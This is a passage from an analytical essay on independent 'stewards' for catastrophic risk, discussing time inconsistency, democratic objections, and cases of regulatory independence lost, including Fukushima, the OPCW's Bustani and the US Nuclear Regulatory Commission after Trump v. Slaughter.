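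This is time inconsistency, the tendency to choose the plan that looks best and then abandon it when the time comes to carry it out. It does not affect every safeguard, as we can see by comparing three that each cost 10 but have different benefits.

| Expected benefit | Value a year ahead | Value when the year comes | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.2 | −5.2 | Never adopts the plan |
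| 15 | 3 | −1 | Adopts the plan, then drops it |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | Adopts the plan and carries it out |

With these figures, the government changes its mind only when the benefit is between 10 and about 16.7. Above that, even a biased government keeps its promise.

A government can also be short-sighted without being inconsistent. Suppose it multiplies costs and benefits by 0.6 for every year of delay. A year ahead, the cost counts as 6 and the benefit as 5.4, so the safeguard is worth −0.6 and the government never adopts it. This government cares too little about the future, but it breaks no promises and has no plan that a steward could help it keep.

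The best-known work on the subject, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), describes a different mechanism. Its example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams or levees there. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best choice, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees. The government fails because people base today's decisions on what they expect it to do later. Kydland and Prescott say that the problem is "not due to myopia", because their government considers the whole future. The example with the 0.6 is closer to a 1968 model by the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, in which generations have conflicting preferences.

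Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasises that the flood-plain result is surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households with no conflicts of interest. Technology could easily produce the same pattern. A company might build a business on a dangerous process because it expects that no government will close it down once hospitals and thousands of workers depend on it. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives prudential regulation, the rules that keep banks sound, as another case where limiting officials' discretion can improve the outcome.

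### What delegation can repair

Majone writes that politicians may hand power to independent agencies to gain expertise, to save the time it takes to agree on details, or to avoid blame, but he thinks the main reason today is credible commitment. A majority cannot bind the next majority, so others have little reason to trust its promises unless it gives the decision to someone who will keep them. In one of his examples, an American city could let a company build waterworks and then force its prices below cost, which made companies reluctant to invest. Between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states created utility commissions, and some historians think they did so to protect investors from the cities.

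In the worked example, the government would hand the safeguard to a steward a year in advance, when it values the plan at 3. The steward weighs the present and the future equally, so when the year comes it values the safeguard at 15 − 10 = 5 and applies it. By then the government regrets the decision but no longer controls it.

Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, states two conditions for this delegation to work. The agent must not be prone to the same reversals, and the government must be unable to influence its decisions. This delegation is unusual because people normally choose agents who share their goals. The second condition can probably be weaker than Gilardi makes it. Cancelling the safeguard would gain the government 1, so an obstacle that reduced that gain by slightly more than 1 would be enough to stop it. A government with a steeper bias, which multiplied future payoffs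 by 0.3, would gain 5.5 by cancelling, so the obstacle would have to be bigger.

The flood plain problem is harder to solve, because even a wise and far-sighted steward would build the levees once the houses were there, since that would then be the best thing to do. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules, such as a law against building on the plain, and giving an independent official wide discretion does not meet that demand. Brownsword's narrow mission partly substitutes for such rules. A steward who may not weigh jobs and profits against the commons has no reason to spare a company with a dangerous process, and investors who know this will put their money elsewhere. But the same steward would certainly help to contain a virus that had escaped from a laboratory, and the people running the laboratory know this. For such cases the steward needs the power to refuse a licence before the work begins.

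Governments have a weaker incentive to make credible promises about catastrophic risk than about utilities. A city government that could not make credible promises quickly suffered from lost investment, but investors do not withdraw capital from a country because its plans for preventing pandemics are unreliable. Elgie and McMenamin (2005) found that French agencies were more independent where the state was opening a market and needed to make a credible commitment, and that the complexity of the policy also made a difference. This finding is consistent with Majone's theory and suggests that governments will be slower to give real independence to a body whose beneficiaries are mostly abroad or unborn.

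Independence helps with some of the other causes of neglect once a steward exists. Its staff would think about rare disasters every working day, whether or not voters could picture one, and they would not have to win the next election. But a public that cannot imagine a catastrophe is unlikely to demand a steward, and a consistently impatient government will not create one. Independence also does not make a steward count foreign lives. A national steward whose legal mandate is to protect the nation could be as independent of ministers as a judge is and still reject the 3-billion-dollar safeguard. It would need a wider mandate to count the benefits abroad.

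An international steward could have that mandate, and Majone gives another reason to want one. If governments agree on strict pollution rules but enforce them separately, each will be tempted to go easy on its own companies, and the others will struggle to detect it. He argues that this is why European states gave common institutions more power over the environment than the single market required. Governments inspecting their own laboratories would face a similar temptation. But an international body can become political too. Two years later, Majone (2000) warned that the growing politicisation of the European Commission threatened its ability to make credible commitments.

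### The democratic objection

The American political scientist Robert Dahl made the fullest case against rule by experts, which he called guardianship and traced to Plato, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Its defenders say that governing well takes moral understanding, the will to act on it, and technical knowledge, and that the few people who have all three should govern the rest. The argument for stewards is similar. It holds that experts should have power that voters cannot easily take away, because experts take account of rare catastrophes that voters overlook.

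Defenders of guardianship often compare rulers to doctors. Dahl replied that a patient can ignore her doctor's advice or find another doctor, but a guardian's subjects can do neither. He accepted delegating decisions to experts only if the people kept final control and could take the decisions back.

He also denied that expertise settles public questions. Experts can use technical knowledge to predict what a policy will probably do, but not to decide whether its benefits outweigh its harms, and nobody has a science of morals that could decide this for them. This is especially clear in decisions about risk. Suppose one policy gives everyone a modest but safe improvement in health, and another gives a much larger improvement on average with a tiny chance of disaster. Two virologists who agree on every probability may still choose differently because one of them minds the disaster more. Neither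 has made a scientific mistake, and neither has any authority to choose for the other people affected.

Dahl doubted that guardians would stay virtuous, and there is a separate literature on the fear that stewards might become despots. He also thought that people develop morally by taking responsibility for their common affairs. This is a problem for Brownsword, who counts the conditions of moral agency as part of the commons. Citizens who left every dangerous choice to a steward could become like Vallor's contented Athenians, protected by rules they had stopped thinking about.

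In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl argued that Americans had in practice already handed decisions about nuclear war to a small group of guardians, with very little public debate. He thought that knowing how a missile works gave nobody special insight into when it would be right to fire one.

Brownsword could answer that no majority is entitled to destroy the commons, because democracy depends on it. But that does not settle how much risk is too much. Almost everyone agrees that humanity should survive, but people disagree about whether to give up a promising line of vaccine research for a one in ten million reduction in the danger.

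A better answer is that national democracies also impose risks on people who have no vote in them. If a majority in one country votes to accept a risk of a pandemic, billions of people elsewhere have to bear that risk too. This weakens any government's claim to decide alone, although it does not show that experts should decide instead. A democratic world body would be the natural remedy, but in a 1999 essay Dahl argued that international organisations are not democratic and probably cannot be. People who want an international steward may therefore have to accept some loss of democracy and argue that the gain in safety justifies it.

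### Can politics set the goal?

The usual compromise is to let politicians set a body's objectives and let the body choose how to meet them. This gives the body instrument independence but not goal independence, which would let it set its own objectives. For example, the British government sets an inflation target of 2 per cent, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. Under a similar arrangement for stewardship, elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and the steward would work out how to stay within that limit. The value judgement would remain under democratic control, and the steward would still carry out safeguards that politicians were tempted to drop.

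A statute can limit the steward to choosing means only if the goal it sets is precise enough to constrain the steward. "Protect the commons" is not precise enough, because it leaves open what belongs to the commons and how small a risk must be before the steward may ignore it. A steward given this goal would in practice have goal independence as well.

A numerical limit on risk would help, though less than it seems. Suppose politicians allow the steward to license any project with less than a one in a million chance of causing a global catastrophe. If it licenses 1,000 projects a year at that limit, the total risk is about one in a thousand each year and almost 10 per cent over a century. Lowering the limit to one in a hundred million would reduce the risk over a century to about 0.1 per cent, but would probably also stop much useful medicine. Politicians would have to limit the total risk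 as well as the risk from each project, and they would need to understand what benefits they were giving up.

Even then, nobody can check the result as they can check inflation against a monthly price index. A century without a catastrophe would not prove that the yearly risk had been below one in a thousand, since a world with ten times that risk would still have about a one in three chance of avoiding one. The steward would also be the one estimating the probabilities, so it could decide most cases by estimating high or low while claiming to follow the politicians' target. Dividing goals from means is still worthwhile, because it puts the value judgement in a public document that people can dispute. But it leaves the steward with much more discretion over its target than a central bank has.

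Voters therefore need some way to overrule the steward, but an immediate override would bring back the reversal that justified delegation. The worked example suggests letting the legislature cancel any safeguard, but only with a year's notice. By the time the government wants to save the 10, it is too late to cancel that year's safeguard. It can still vote to cancel next year's, but that one is worth 3 to it, so it leaves the safeguard alone. A majority that put the true benefit at only 8 would vote to cancel, and the cancellation would take effect a year later. The delay stops a government from acting on a passing temptation but still lets a majority act on a settled judgement. This is close to the difference Dahl saw between delegating control and giving it away.

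A notice period would be dangerous if the steward had wrongly blocked a vaccine during an epidemic. It would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and governments can often find grounds to declare one. Majone's point about majorities also applies, because a legislature could avoid the notice period by repealing it, unless a constitution or treaty prevented this.

Majone himself would keep regulators independent and address the problem of legitimacy by making them more accountable. He later argued in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (Majone, 2001) that the fiduciary principle should be central to how such bodies work. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, holds power for someone else's benefit. This suits a steward who acts for people not yet born, but a trustee normally has a document that defines the trust, and here that document would be as vague as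 the goal.

### Reforms inside politics

Some reformers, including Wiener, would rather make politics less short-sighted than take decisions away from politicians. In his 2010 talk, Wiener recommended oversight bodies at the centre of government, such as the US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews proposed regulations for the president. Such a body can send back a proposal that would do more harm than good and prompt departments to deal with rare risks they have ignored. It can also notice when a measure against one catastrophe makes another more likely, which a specialised agency might miss. But it answers to the head of government, so it plans only as far ahead as he or she does.

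The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed four changes in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021). Research institutions within government would study the long term. Posterity impact assessments would examine how proposed laws affect future people. Futures assemblies of randomly chosen citizens would deliberate on those people's behalf, and a legislative chamber would represent them. The research and assessments would inform a government that is unaware of a danger, but they wouldn't help with one that understands the danger and still prefers to save the money. A chamber with a veto could stop a harmful law, but it might have nothing to veto if the government failed to buy a safeguard.

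Experts cannot determine how much catastrophic risk a society should accept, and citizens' assemblies are better suited to that question. Their members do not stand for re-election, and they can spend weeks on a subject that most voters never consider. Dahl favoured a similar group of about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, who would study an issue and announce their view. Such a group could recommend an acceptable level of risk and leave the legislature to adopt it. Its members would still be living people from one country, and whoever chose the experts who briefed them would have considerable influence.

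Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson applied these ideas to New Zealand in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021). They compared eight options for who would do the work and preferred a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who would be supported by a select committee and answer to Parliament rather than ministers. They rejected the alternatives for practical reasons. The risk team in the prime minister's department keeps its register secret, and the chief science adviser's series of risk reports stopped when his term ended and the government changed.

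Boyd and Wilson want the commissioner to be "apolitical", but they also say that the risk appetite of the public and of future generations should determine which risks a country accepts. They would gauge it through surveys, citizen juries and hui (Māori assemblies). This is a sensible division, although future generations cannot be surveyed. The commissioner could only advise, and Boyd and Wilson admit that governments seem sometimes to ignore the existing commissioner for the environment. They put more faith in publicity, which they call a commitment device, because a government that has announced a risk must either deal with it or openly accept it. In their worked example, the embarrassment of openly accepting the risk needs to carry a penalty of only slightly more than 1 for the government.

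Ord's plan for the United Kingdom gives more power to its central figure, a Chief Risk Officer, who could assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. Eight small units in government departments would manage particular risks, from engineered diseases to failures of the electrical grid. A separate institute of 13 people, legally independent and able to raise its own money, would audit the work. Ord put the total cost at 8.26 million pounds a year, about half of it for carrying out the first changes.

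He wants the officer to have significant independence from politics as well as strong, vocal political support, but the officer could lose that support as soon as they criticised a popular minister. His solution is for the officer to report both to the head of the civil service and to a committee chaired by the head of the institute. That would make it harder for the government to silence the officer quietly, but ministers would still control the budget of everyone except the institute.

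National bodies like these would cost little, and they leave value judgements with people voters can remove. They could correct much of the forgetfulness and some of the broken promises, but they would do less about the problem that benefits go to other countries. A commissioner in Wellington can urge other countries to cooperate but cannot inspect their laboratories, and New Zealand's voters have no more reason than anyone else to pay for the world's safety.

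## Does formal independence work, and how is it lost?

Lawmakers can protect a steward by giving its head a fixed term, securing its budget and forbidding outside instructions. Such formal independence seems to improve a body's work where researchers can measure the results, though the evidence is weaker than people often assume. A body can also have much less independence in practice than its statute suggests. An industry may gain more influence over a regulator than ministers have, and a powerful government may get the head of an international agency dismissed.

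### Inflation and the independence of central banks

Most of the statistics are about central banks, because many of them have legal independence and inflation is easy to observe. In the best-known comparison, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers scored the legal independence of central banks in 16 industrial countries by averaging two existing indexes, then compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation was about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no such pattern, so the countries with independent banks seemed to get lower inflation without slower growth or higher unemployment.

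Sixteen countries are too few to establish that independence caused the difference. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial industry lobbies for both low inflation and an independent central bank, so the two would go together even if independence had no effect on inflation. Campillo and Miron, in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), controlled for other possible causes, such as openness to trade and past inflation, and found that independence then explained very little.

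The scores also measure laws, which governments may ignore. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covered up to 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the central bank's governor changed was a better guide to inflation, and this is closer to a measure of actual independence.

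A newer method is to follow a single central bank over time. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) used archives to identify more than 800 personal contacts between American presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 in five years and Bill Clinton had six in eight, according to Maryland Today, the news service of Drechsel's university. The law protected the bank's governors from dismissal without cause under both presidents, so the difference was in how the presidents behaved.

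A president may call the bank's chairman simply to discuss a weak economy, so contact between them does not always involve pressure. Drechsel therefore based his analysis on Nixon's well-documented campaign to make the chairman, Arthur Burns, ease monetary policy before the 1972 election. He fitted a statistical model in which prices, output and presidential contacts respond to one another's past values, and used what historians know about Nixon and Burns to identify the changes in contact that reflected pressure. He found that pressure to ease raised prices strongly and persistently but did not increase economic activity. An earlier version, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, estimated that applying half as much pressure as Nixon for six months would raise the price level by more than 8 per cent.

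This is better evidence of cause than the cross-country comparisons, but it depends heavily on one president. In *Discussion*, her conference slides on the working paper, Handlan (2024) noted that many of the estimated episodes fall in the 1970s, when oil prices were also driving up inflation. Still, Burns gave in without losing his job, and a ban on dismissal does not stop a president from telephoning an official or the official from wanting to please him.

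### Independence and the quality of regulation

The most relevant study of regulators is *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* by Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty (2018). They compared competition authorities, the agencies that police mergers and cartels, in 30 OECD countries, using professional ratings to measure the quality of each authority's work. Authorities with more formal independence from politicians did better work, as did those with more staff and those in countries with a generally capable civil service.

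Koop and Hanretty found no significant effect of formal accountability to politicians on the quality of authorities' decisions. This is mildly encouraging for Brownsword's combination of independence and accountability, because duties to report and explain did not noticeably damage decisions, though they did not noticeably improve them either. The study did not test other kinds of accountability, such as review by courts, and its ratings may partly reflect an authority's reputation.

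Researchers disagree about how far a regulator's formal independence, meaning the independence its statute gives it, determines its independence in practice. Martino Maggetti (2007) examined 16 West European regulators and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Hanretty and Koop (2013) used a larger sample and found that formal independence was an important influence. These results are compatible if legal protection makes actual independence more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

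### Measuring disasters that do not happen

A steward succeeds when a catastrophe does not happen, so the same research is almost impossible. Suppose that each nuclear regulator under political control allows a serious accident once in a hundred years on average, and each independent one once in two hundred. A researcher who followed fifteen regulators of each kind for forty years would expect six accidents in the first group and three in the second. Even though independence halves the danger, there is about a one in five chance that the independent group would have at least as many accidents as the other. A researcher studying global catastrophes would have only one world to observe.

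A competition authority also deals with many companies whose interests conflict, so a firm that dislikes a merger will often supply evidence against it, whereas a nuclear regulator deals with a few operators, all of whom may prefer lighter rules. A steward would need independence from both politicians and industry, but the studies above measure independence from politicians and give little information about independence from industry.

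The statistics therefore give a modest reason to expect that formal independence would help a steward. Bodies that had some protection but lost their independence anyway, or never really had it, are more useful for seeing how it might fail.

### Capture by industry: Japan before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. In July 2012 a commission of inquiry set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator.

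The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so an official who was tough on the nuclear industry might later work for people whose policy he had obstructed.

The inquiry found that the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all its electricity. The agency knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but it gave no specific order. In the early 1990s a separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. It asked the operators to help write the reasons this was unnecessary. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators required precautions that might have helped at Fukushima. The Japanese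 agency learned of them but did not tell the operators.

Regulators can be captured without being bribed. The operators knew much more about their plants than the regulators did, and both wanted to avoid the shutdowns and lawsuits that stricter rules might bring. A regulator who has to ask a company's engineers whether a danger is serious will probably come to see it as they do.

Japan had accepted an international duty to prevent this. Article 8 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each country to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The agency and the ministry's energy office were different units, so Japan could claim to comply. In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency accepted that the regulator was effectively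 independent of the energy office, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. The convention relies on countries to review one another's reports and gives nobody the power to order a change.

Japan's old nuclear regulator sat inside the ministry that wanted more reactors, and it lacked the expertise to challenge the operators. In September 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority as a separate commission and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Independence and expertise both matter. If the old agency had left the ministry but still depended on TEPCO for its technical judgements, greater distance from politicians might have strengthened the company's influence.

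### Removal of the head: José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the inspectors and budget that its biological counterpart lacks, but in 2002 it could not protect its head. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had become its first director-general in 1997, and its members unanimously re-elected him in 2000 for a term due to run until 2005.

Early in 2002 the United States accused Bustani of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. He believed the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Iraq had joined, his inspectors could have gone there while the American government was considering war. American officials denied this motive. Bustani refused to resign, and in March the United States failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed in the executive council for a vote of no confidence in him.

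The United States then obtained a special session of all the member states in The Hague. It paid about 22 per cent of the budget, had already held back money, and signalled to other members that it might stop paying if Bustani stayed. Even governments with no complaint about him therefore had to consider whether the organisation could survive without its largest contributor. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss him, seven voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions did not count, so the motion easily passed the two-thirds threshold, although the 48 were fewer than half of those taking part and about a third of the organisation's 145 members.

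The Convention forbids the director-general to seek or receive instructions from any government, and it obliges governments not to try to influence him. It gave him a four-year term but contained no rule on whether members could end that term early, or on what grounds.

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The organisation argued that its highest organ had made a political decision, which the tribunal could not review. In July 2003 the judges rejected this argument and ruled for Bustani. They reasoned that officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if those who appointed them could dismiss them at will. A fixed term could end early only in exceptional cases, such as grave misconduct, and only after the official had defended himself before an independent and impartial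 body.

The tribunal set aside the dismissal and awarded Bustani the pay for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros for moral injury. The ruling established a useful principle but came too late to protect the office. Bustani's successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had already been in office for a year, and Bustani never returned. The organisation had to pay the damages from a budget funded by all its members, so the ruling cost the United States very little.

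A rule that allowed dismissal only on stated grounds, after a hearing, and by a majority of all members would have made the vote much harder to win. Funding mattered at least as much, because governments could have amended or reinterpreted even a good removal rule to keep a contributor that paid more than a fifth of the budget. The organisation also needed reserves, or other income that no single member could withhold.

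### Abolition and demotion: commissioners for future generations

Israel and Hungary each created an office to represent people not yet born, and each weakened or closed it within a few years. Neither government had to find the commissioner guilty of wrongdoing to do this.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, to lead it. He could demand information from public bodies and comment on draft laws. Legislators had to give him reasonable time to prepare his opinion, so he could also slow a bill down. Some members of the Knesset resented this power and complained about the commission's cost. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and in 2010 it formally abolished the office. Shoham served his full term, but the Knesset did not have to replace him.

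Hungary's commissioner had stronger powers. Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, in 2008 for six years. He could investigate complaints, comment on bills, ask people to stop damaging the environment and take them to court if they refused. In 2010 the Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution. From January 2012 this constitution replaced Hungary's four parliamentary commissioners with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The guardian of future generations became one of the new commissioner's deputies, with fewer staff and much less power to act alone. Fülöp left later that year, well before his term was due to end.

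The same reform removed Hungary's data protection commissioner. European Union law, which no majority in Hungary's parliament could repeal, required data protection authorities to act with complete independence. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken this law by ending his term early. He did not get his job back either, but EU law had given him a protection that Fülöp lacked.

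Both offices depended on the support of the legislatures they were supposed to criticise. Israel could have required a commissioner to stay until a successor took over, which would have forced the Knesset to abolish the office openly in 2006. Even a clause in Hungary's old constitution would not have protected its office, because the governing party could replace the constitution. Only an outside commitment, such as a treaty enforced by a court, could have restrained a majority of that size. The parliamentary commissioner that Boyd and Wilson recommend for New Zealand would be even easier to abolish, since an ordinary act of parliament would be enough.

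### Executive control: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The United States once had an arrangement like the one that failed in Japan. A single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided it in 1974 and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Five commissioners lead the NRC for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may come from the same party. Under the statute, the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

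President Donald Trump began to bring the agency under closer control in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. The order required independent agencies to submit important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that Wiener recommended as a cure for short-sighted government. It also required them to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that supports advanced reactors, complained that the order made rule-making less transparent. Previously, technical staff drafted the rules and sent them openly to the commissioners, who also deliberated openly.

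In May 2025 Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to decide on new reactors within 18 months and licence renewals within 12. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) explains that the deadlines are enforced through limits on the fees the agency can recover. This gives the NRC a financial reason to finish on time even when its reviewers still have doubts.

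In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under Biden, without giving any of the reasons the statute allows. Hanson's term had four years left.

The case that tested such dismissals began in March 2025, when Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC's statute listed the same three grounds for removal as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A federal court ordered her reinstatement, but in September the Supreme Court suspended that ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025) while it considered the case.

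On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* that FTC commissioners' protection from removal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that officers who use it act on the president's behalf. He concluded that the president must be able to remove them, because only then do they answer to the president and the president to the people. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners.

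Roberts also doubted that independent agencies are independent, arguing that an agency freed from the president often becomes more subservient to Congress. This matters to anyone designing a steward, because removing one source of influence may strengthen another. His argument about accountability resembles Dahl's insistence that the people keep final control, but Congress is elected too, and it had chosen to protect these officers. After the ruling, Congress can no longer use removal protection to credibly commit that a later president will leave such a regulator alone.

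The Court did not rule directly on the NRC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision probably invalidates removal protections at other commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue on the government's behalf. The NRC makes binding rules and enforces them, so it would struggle to claim an exception. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. Lawyers interviewed for that article disagreed about the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which has similar protections. Joel Eisen thought no legal doctrine now prevented a president from removing its members, while Ari Peskoe noted that the ruling did not explicitly end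 their protection.

The opinion may also affect staff below the commissioners. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was exceptionally broad and cited no exception for civil servants. If later courts read it that way, a president might be able to dismiss an agency's inspectors as well as its commissioners.

On the same day, however, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors by five votes to four. Roberts relied on the founders' belief that monetary policy should be free from political interference, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026). Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only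 agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. The majority's answer is that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the first national banks. A regulator of reactors or engineered viruses has no eighteenth-century predecessor, so it cannot rely on this argument, however strong the practical case for protecting it.

GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Nuclear Power* (2026) that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a net loss of about 500 staff, about a sixth of its workforce, between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that those leaving included many senior executives and specialists (Bloomberg Government, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). The NRC's budget request for 2027 was about 8 per cent below the 2026 level (Nuclear News, *NRC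 commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing*, 2026).

The Japanese inquiry showed how dependent a regulator can become when the industry has most of the expertise, although a smaller staff does not necessarily make a regulator less independent. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, Nilsen (2026) described an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent and leave more of the checking to the plants, while keeping the resident inspectors at each plant. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, compared the danger with the self-inspections that had missed safety problems at Fukushima.

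The agency has also changed how it makes decisions. An October 2026 rule lets applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the energy and defence departments. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* (2026), critics feared that classified data would prevent an independent civilian review. The NRC replied that it would still evaluate every application itself, and added a clause stating that safety standards had not changed. In November it set strict deadlines for hearings where people contest a licence. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the agency also ended its duty to provide a hearing file, but dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers.

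The reforms have defenders. Congress had asked for faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, so some of the changes carry out a law passed before Trump returned to office. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that growing demand for power requires quicker decisions and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, 2026). Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) points out that the agency approved a small reactor in 14 months, although it had once estimated 36. It also quotes the audit office's finding that most interviewees were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety.

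The agency may be approving applications faster because it wastes less time or because it asks fewer questions. Crowell gave a reason for caution when he told senators that the agency was meeting its targets while handling applications more or less one at a time, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. The lack of an accident since 2025 is weak evidence either way, because serious reactor accidents were already very rare.

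It is clearer that commissioners now have less protection if they resist the White House. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, told Clark and colleagues that federal energy regulators had resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal in his first term, but that she strongly doubted they would do so again. Crowell's public criticism shows that dissent was still possible nearly a year after Hanson's dismissal. But he made it before the *Slaughter* ruling, and a commissioner who votes to refuse a favoured reactor takes a bigger risk than one who complains about staffing.

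Writing a safeguard into statute limits how far a president can weaken it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, has advised on reactor safety since the 1950s. Because a 1957 law requires the NRC to have the committee, the president could not abolish it by order. He instead told the agency to reduce it to the minimum that the law required.

On 17 November 2026, the NRC published a rule to do this. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals or examine the agency's safety research every three years. It would also lose the right to recommend a new regulation and receive a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines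 Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a reprint of the agency's announcement, the committee's chairman supports the change as a way to focus on new and important safety questions. But the committee could no longer choose to investigate some older problems that nobody else had noticed.

The Supreme Court's reasoning overrode the NRC's main safeguard, its commissioners' protection from removal, so Congress cannot simply pass that protection again. The Congressional Research Service suggests other methods, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority that includes at least one member of the minority party. These rules would make it harder for a president to push a decision through a commission. But they could stop the commission from acting at all, which would delay a licence for a doubtful reactor but might also delay an order to shut one down.

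## What does the Rule of Law require of a steward?

An independent steward could close a laboratory against the wishes of an elected government. Brownsword would allow this only under the Rule of Law, but he does not specify what a steward would have to do to comply. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what the Rule of Law requires, though they agree on enough to support a demanding list of duties. A steward could meet most of them even when it had to act within hours. The duties to give reasons, to prove its case and to act proportionately are harder to apply to a catastrophe that may never happen.

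### Fuller, Raz and the culture of justification

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight conditions a government must meet to govern people through rules at all. The rules must be general, public, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and fairly stable. They must also be prospective, applying only to what people do after the rules exist. Finally, officials must apply the rules as announced, which Fuller called congruence.

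A government can use a secret rule to tell officials whom to punish, but the people subject to the rule have no chance to follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), Fuller thought that judging people by unpublished or retrospective laws showed indifference to their "powers of self-determination".

Fuller's principles concern general rules, but a steward would spend much of its time on single decisions, such as whether to license one project or close one building. In a 1977 essay, the philosopher Joseph Raz accepted that law needs particular orders, but he wanted "open and relatively stable general rules" to guide them. A steward may therefore issue an order that names one laboratory, as long as a published rule sets out when it may do so.

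Raz compared the Rule of Law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife cut better but does not determine what its owner cuts. He distinguished it from democracy, human rights and justice. His requirements include fair hearings, independent courts and judicial review, but a steward could meet them all and still ban virology without good reason.

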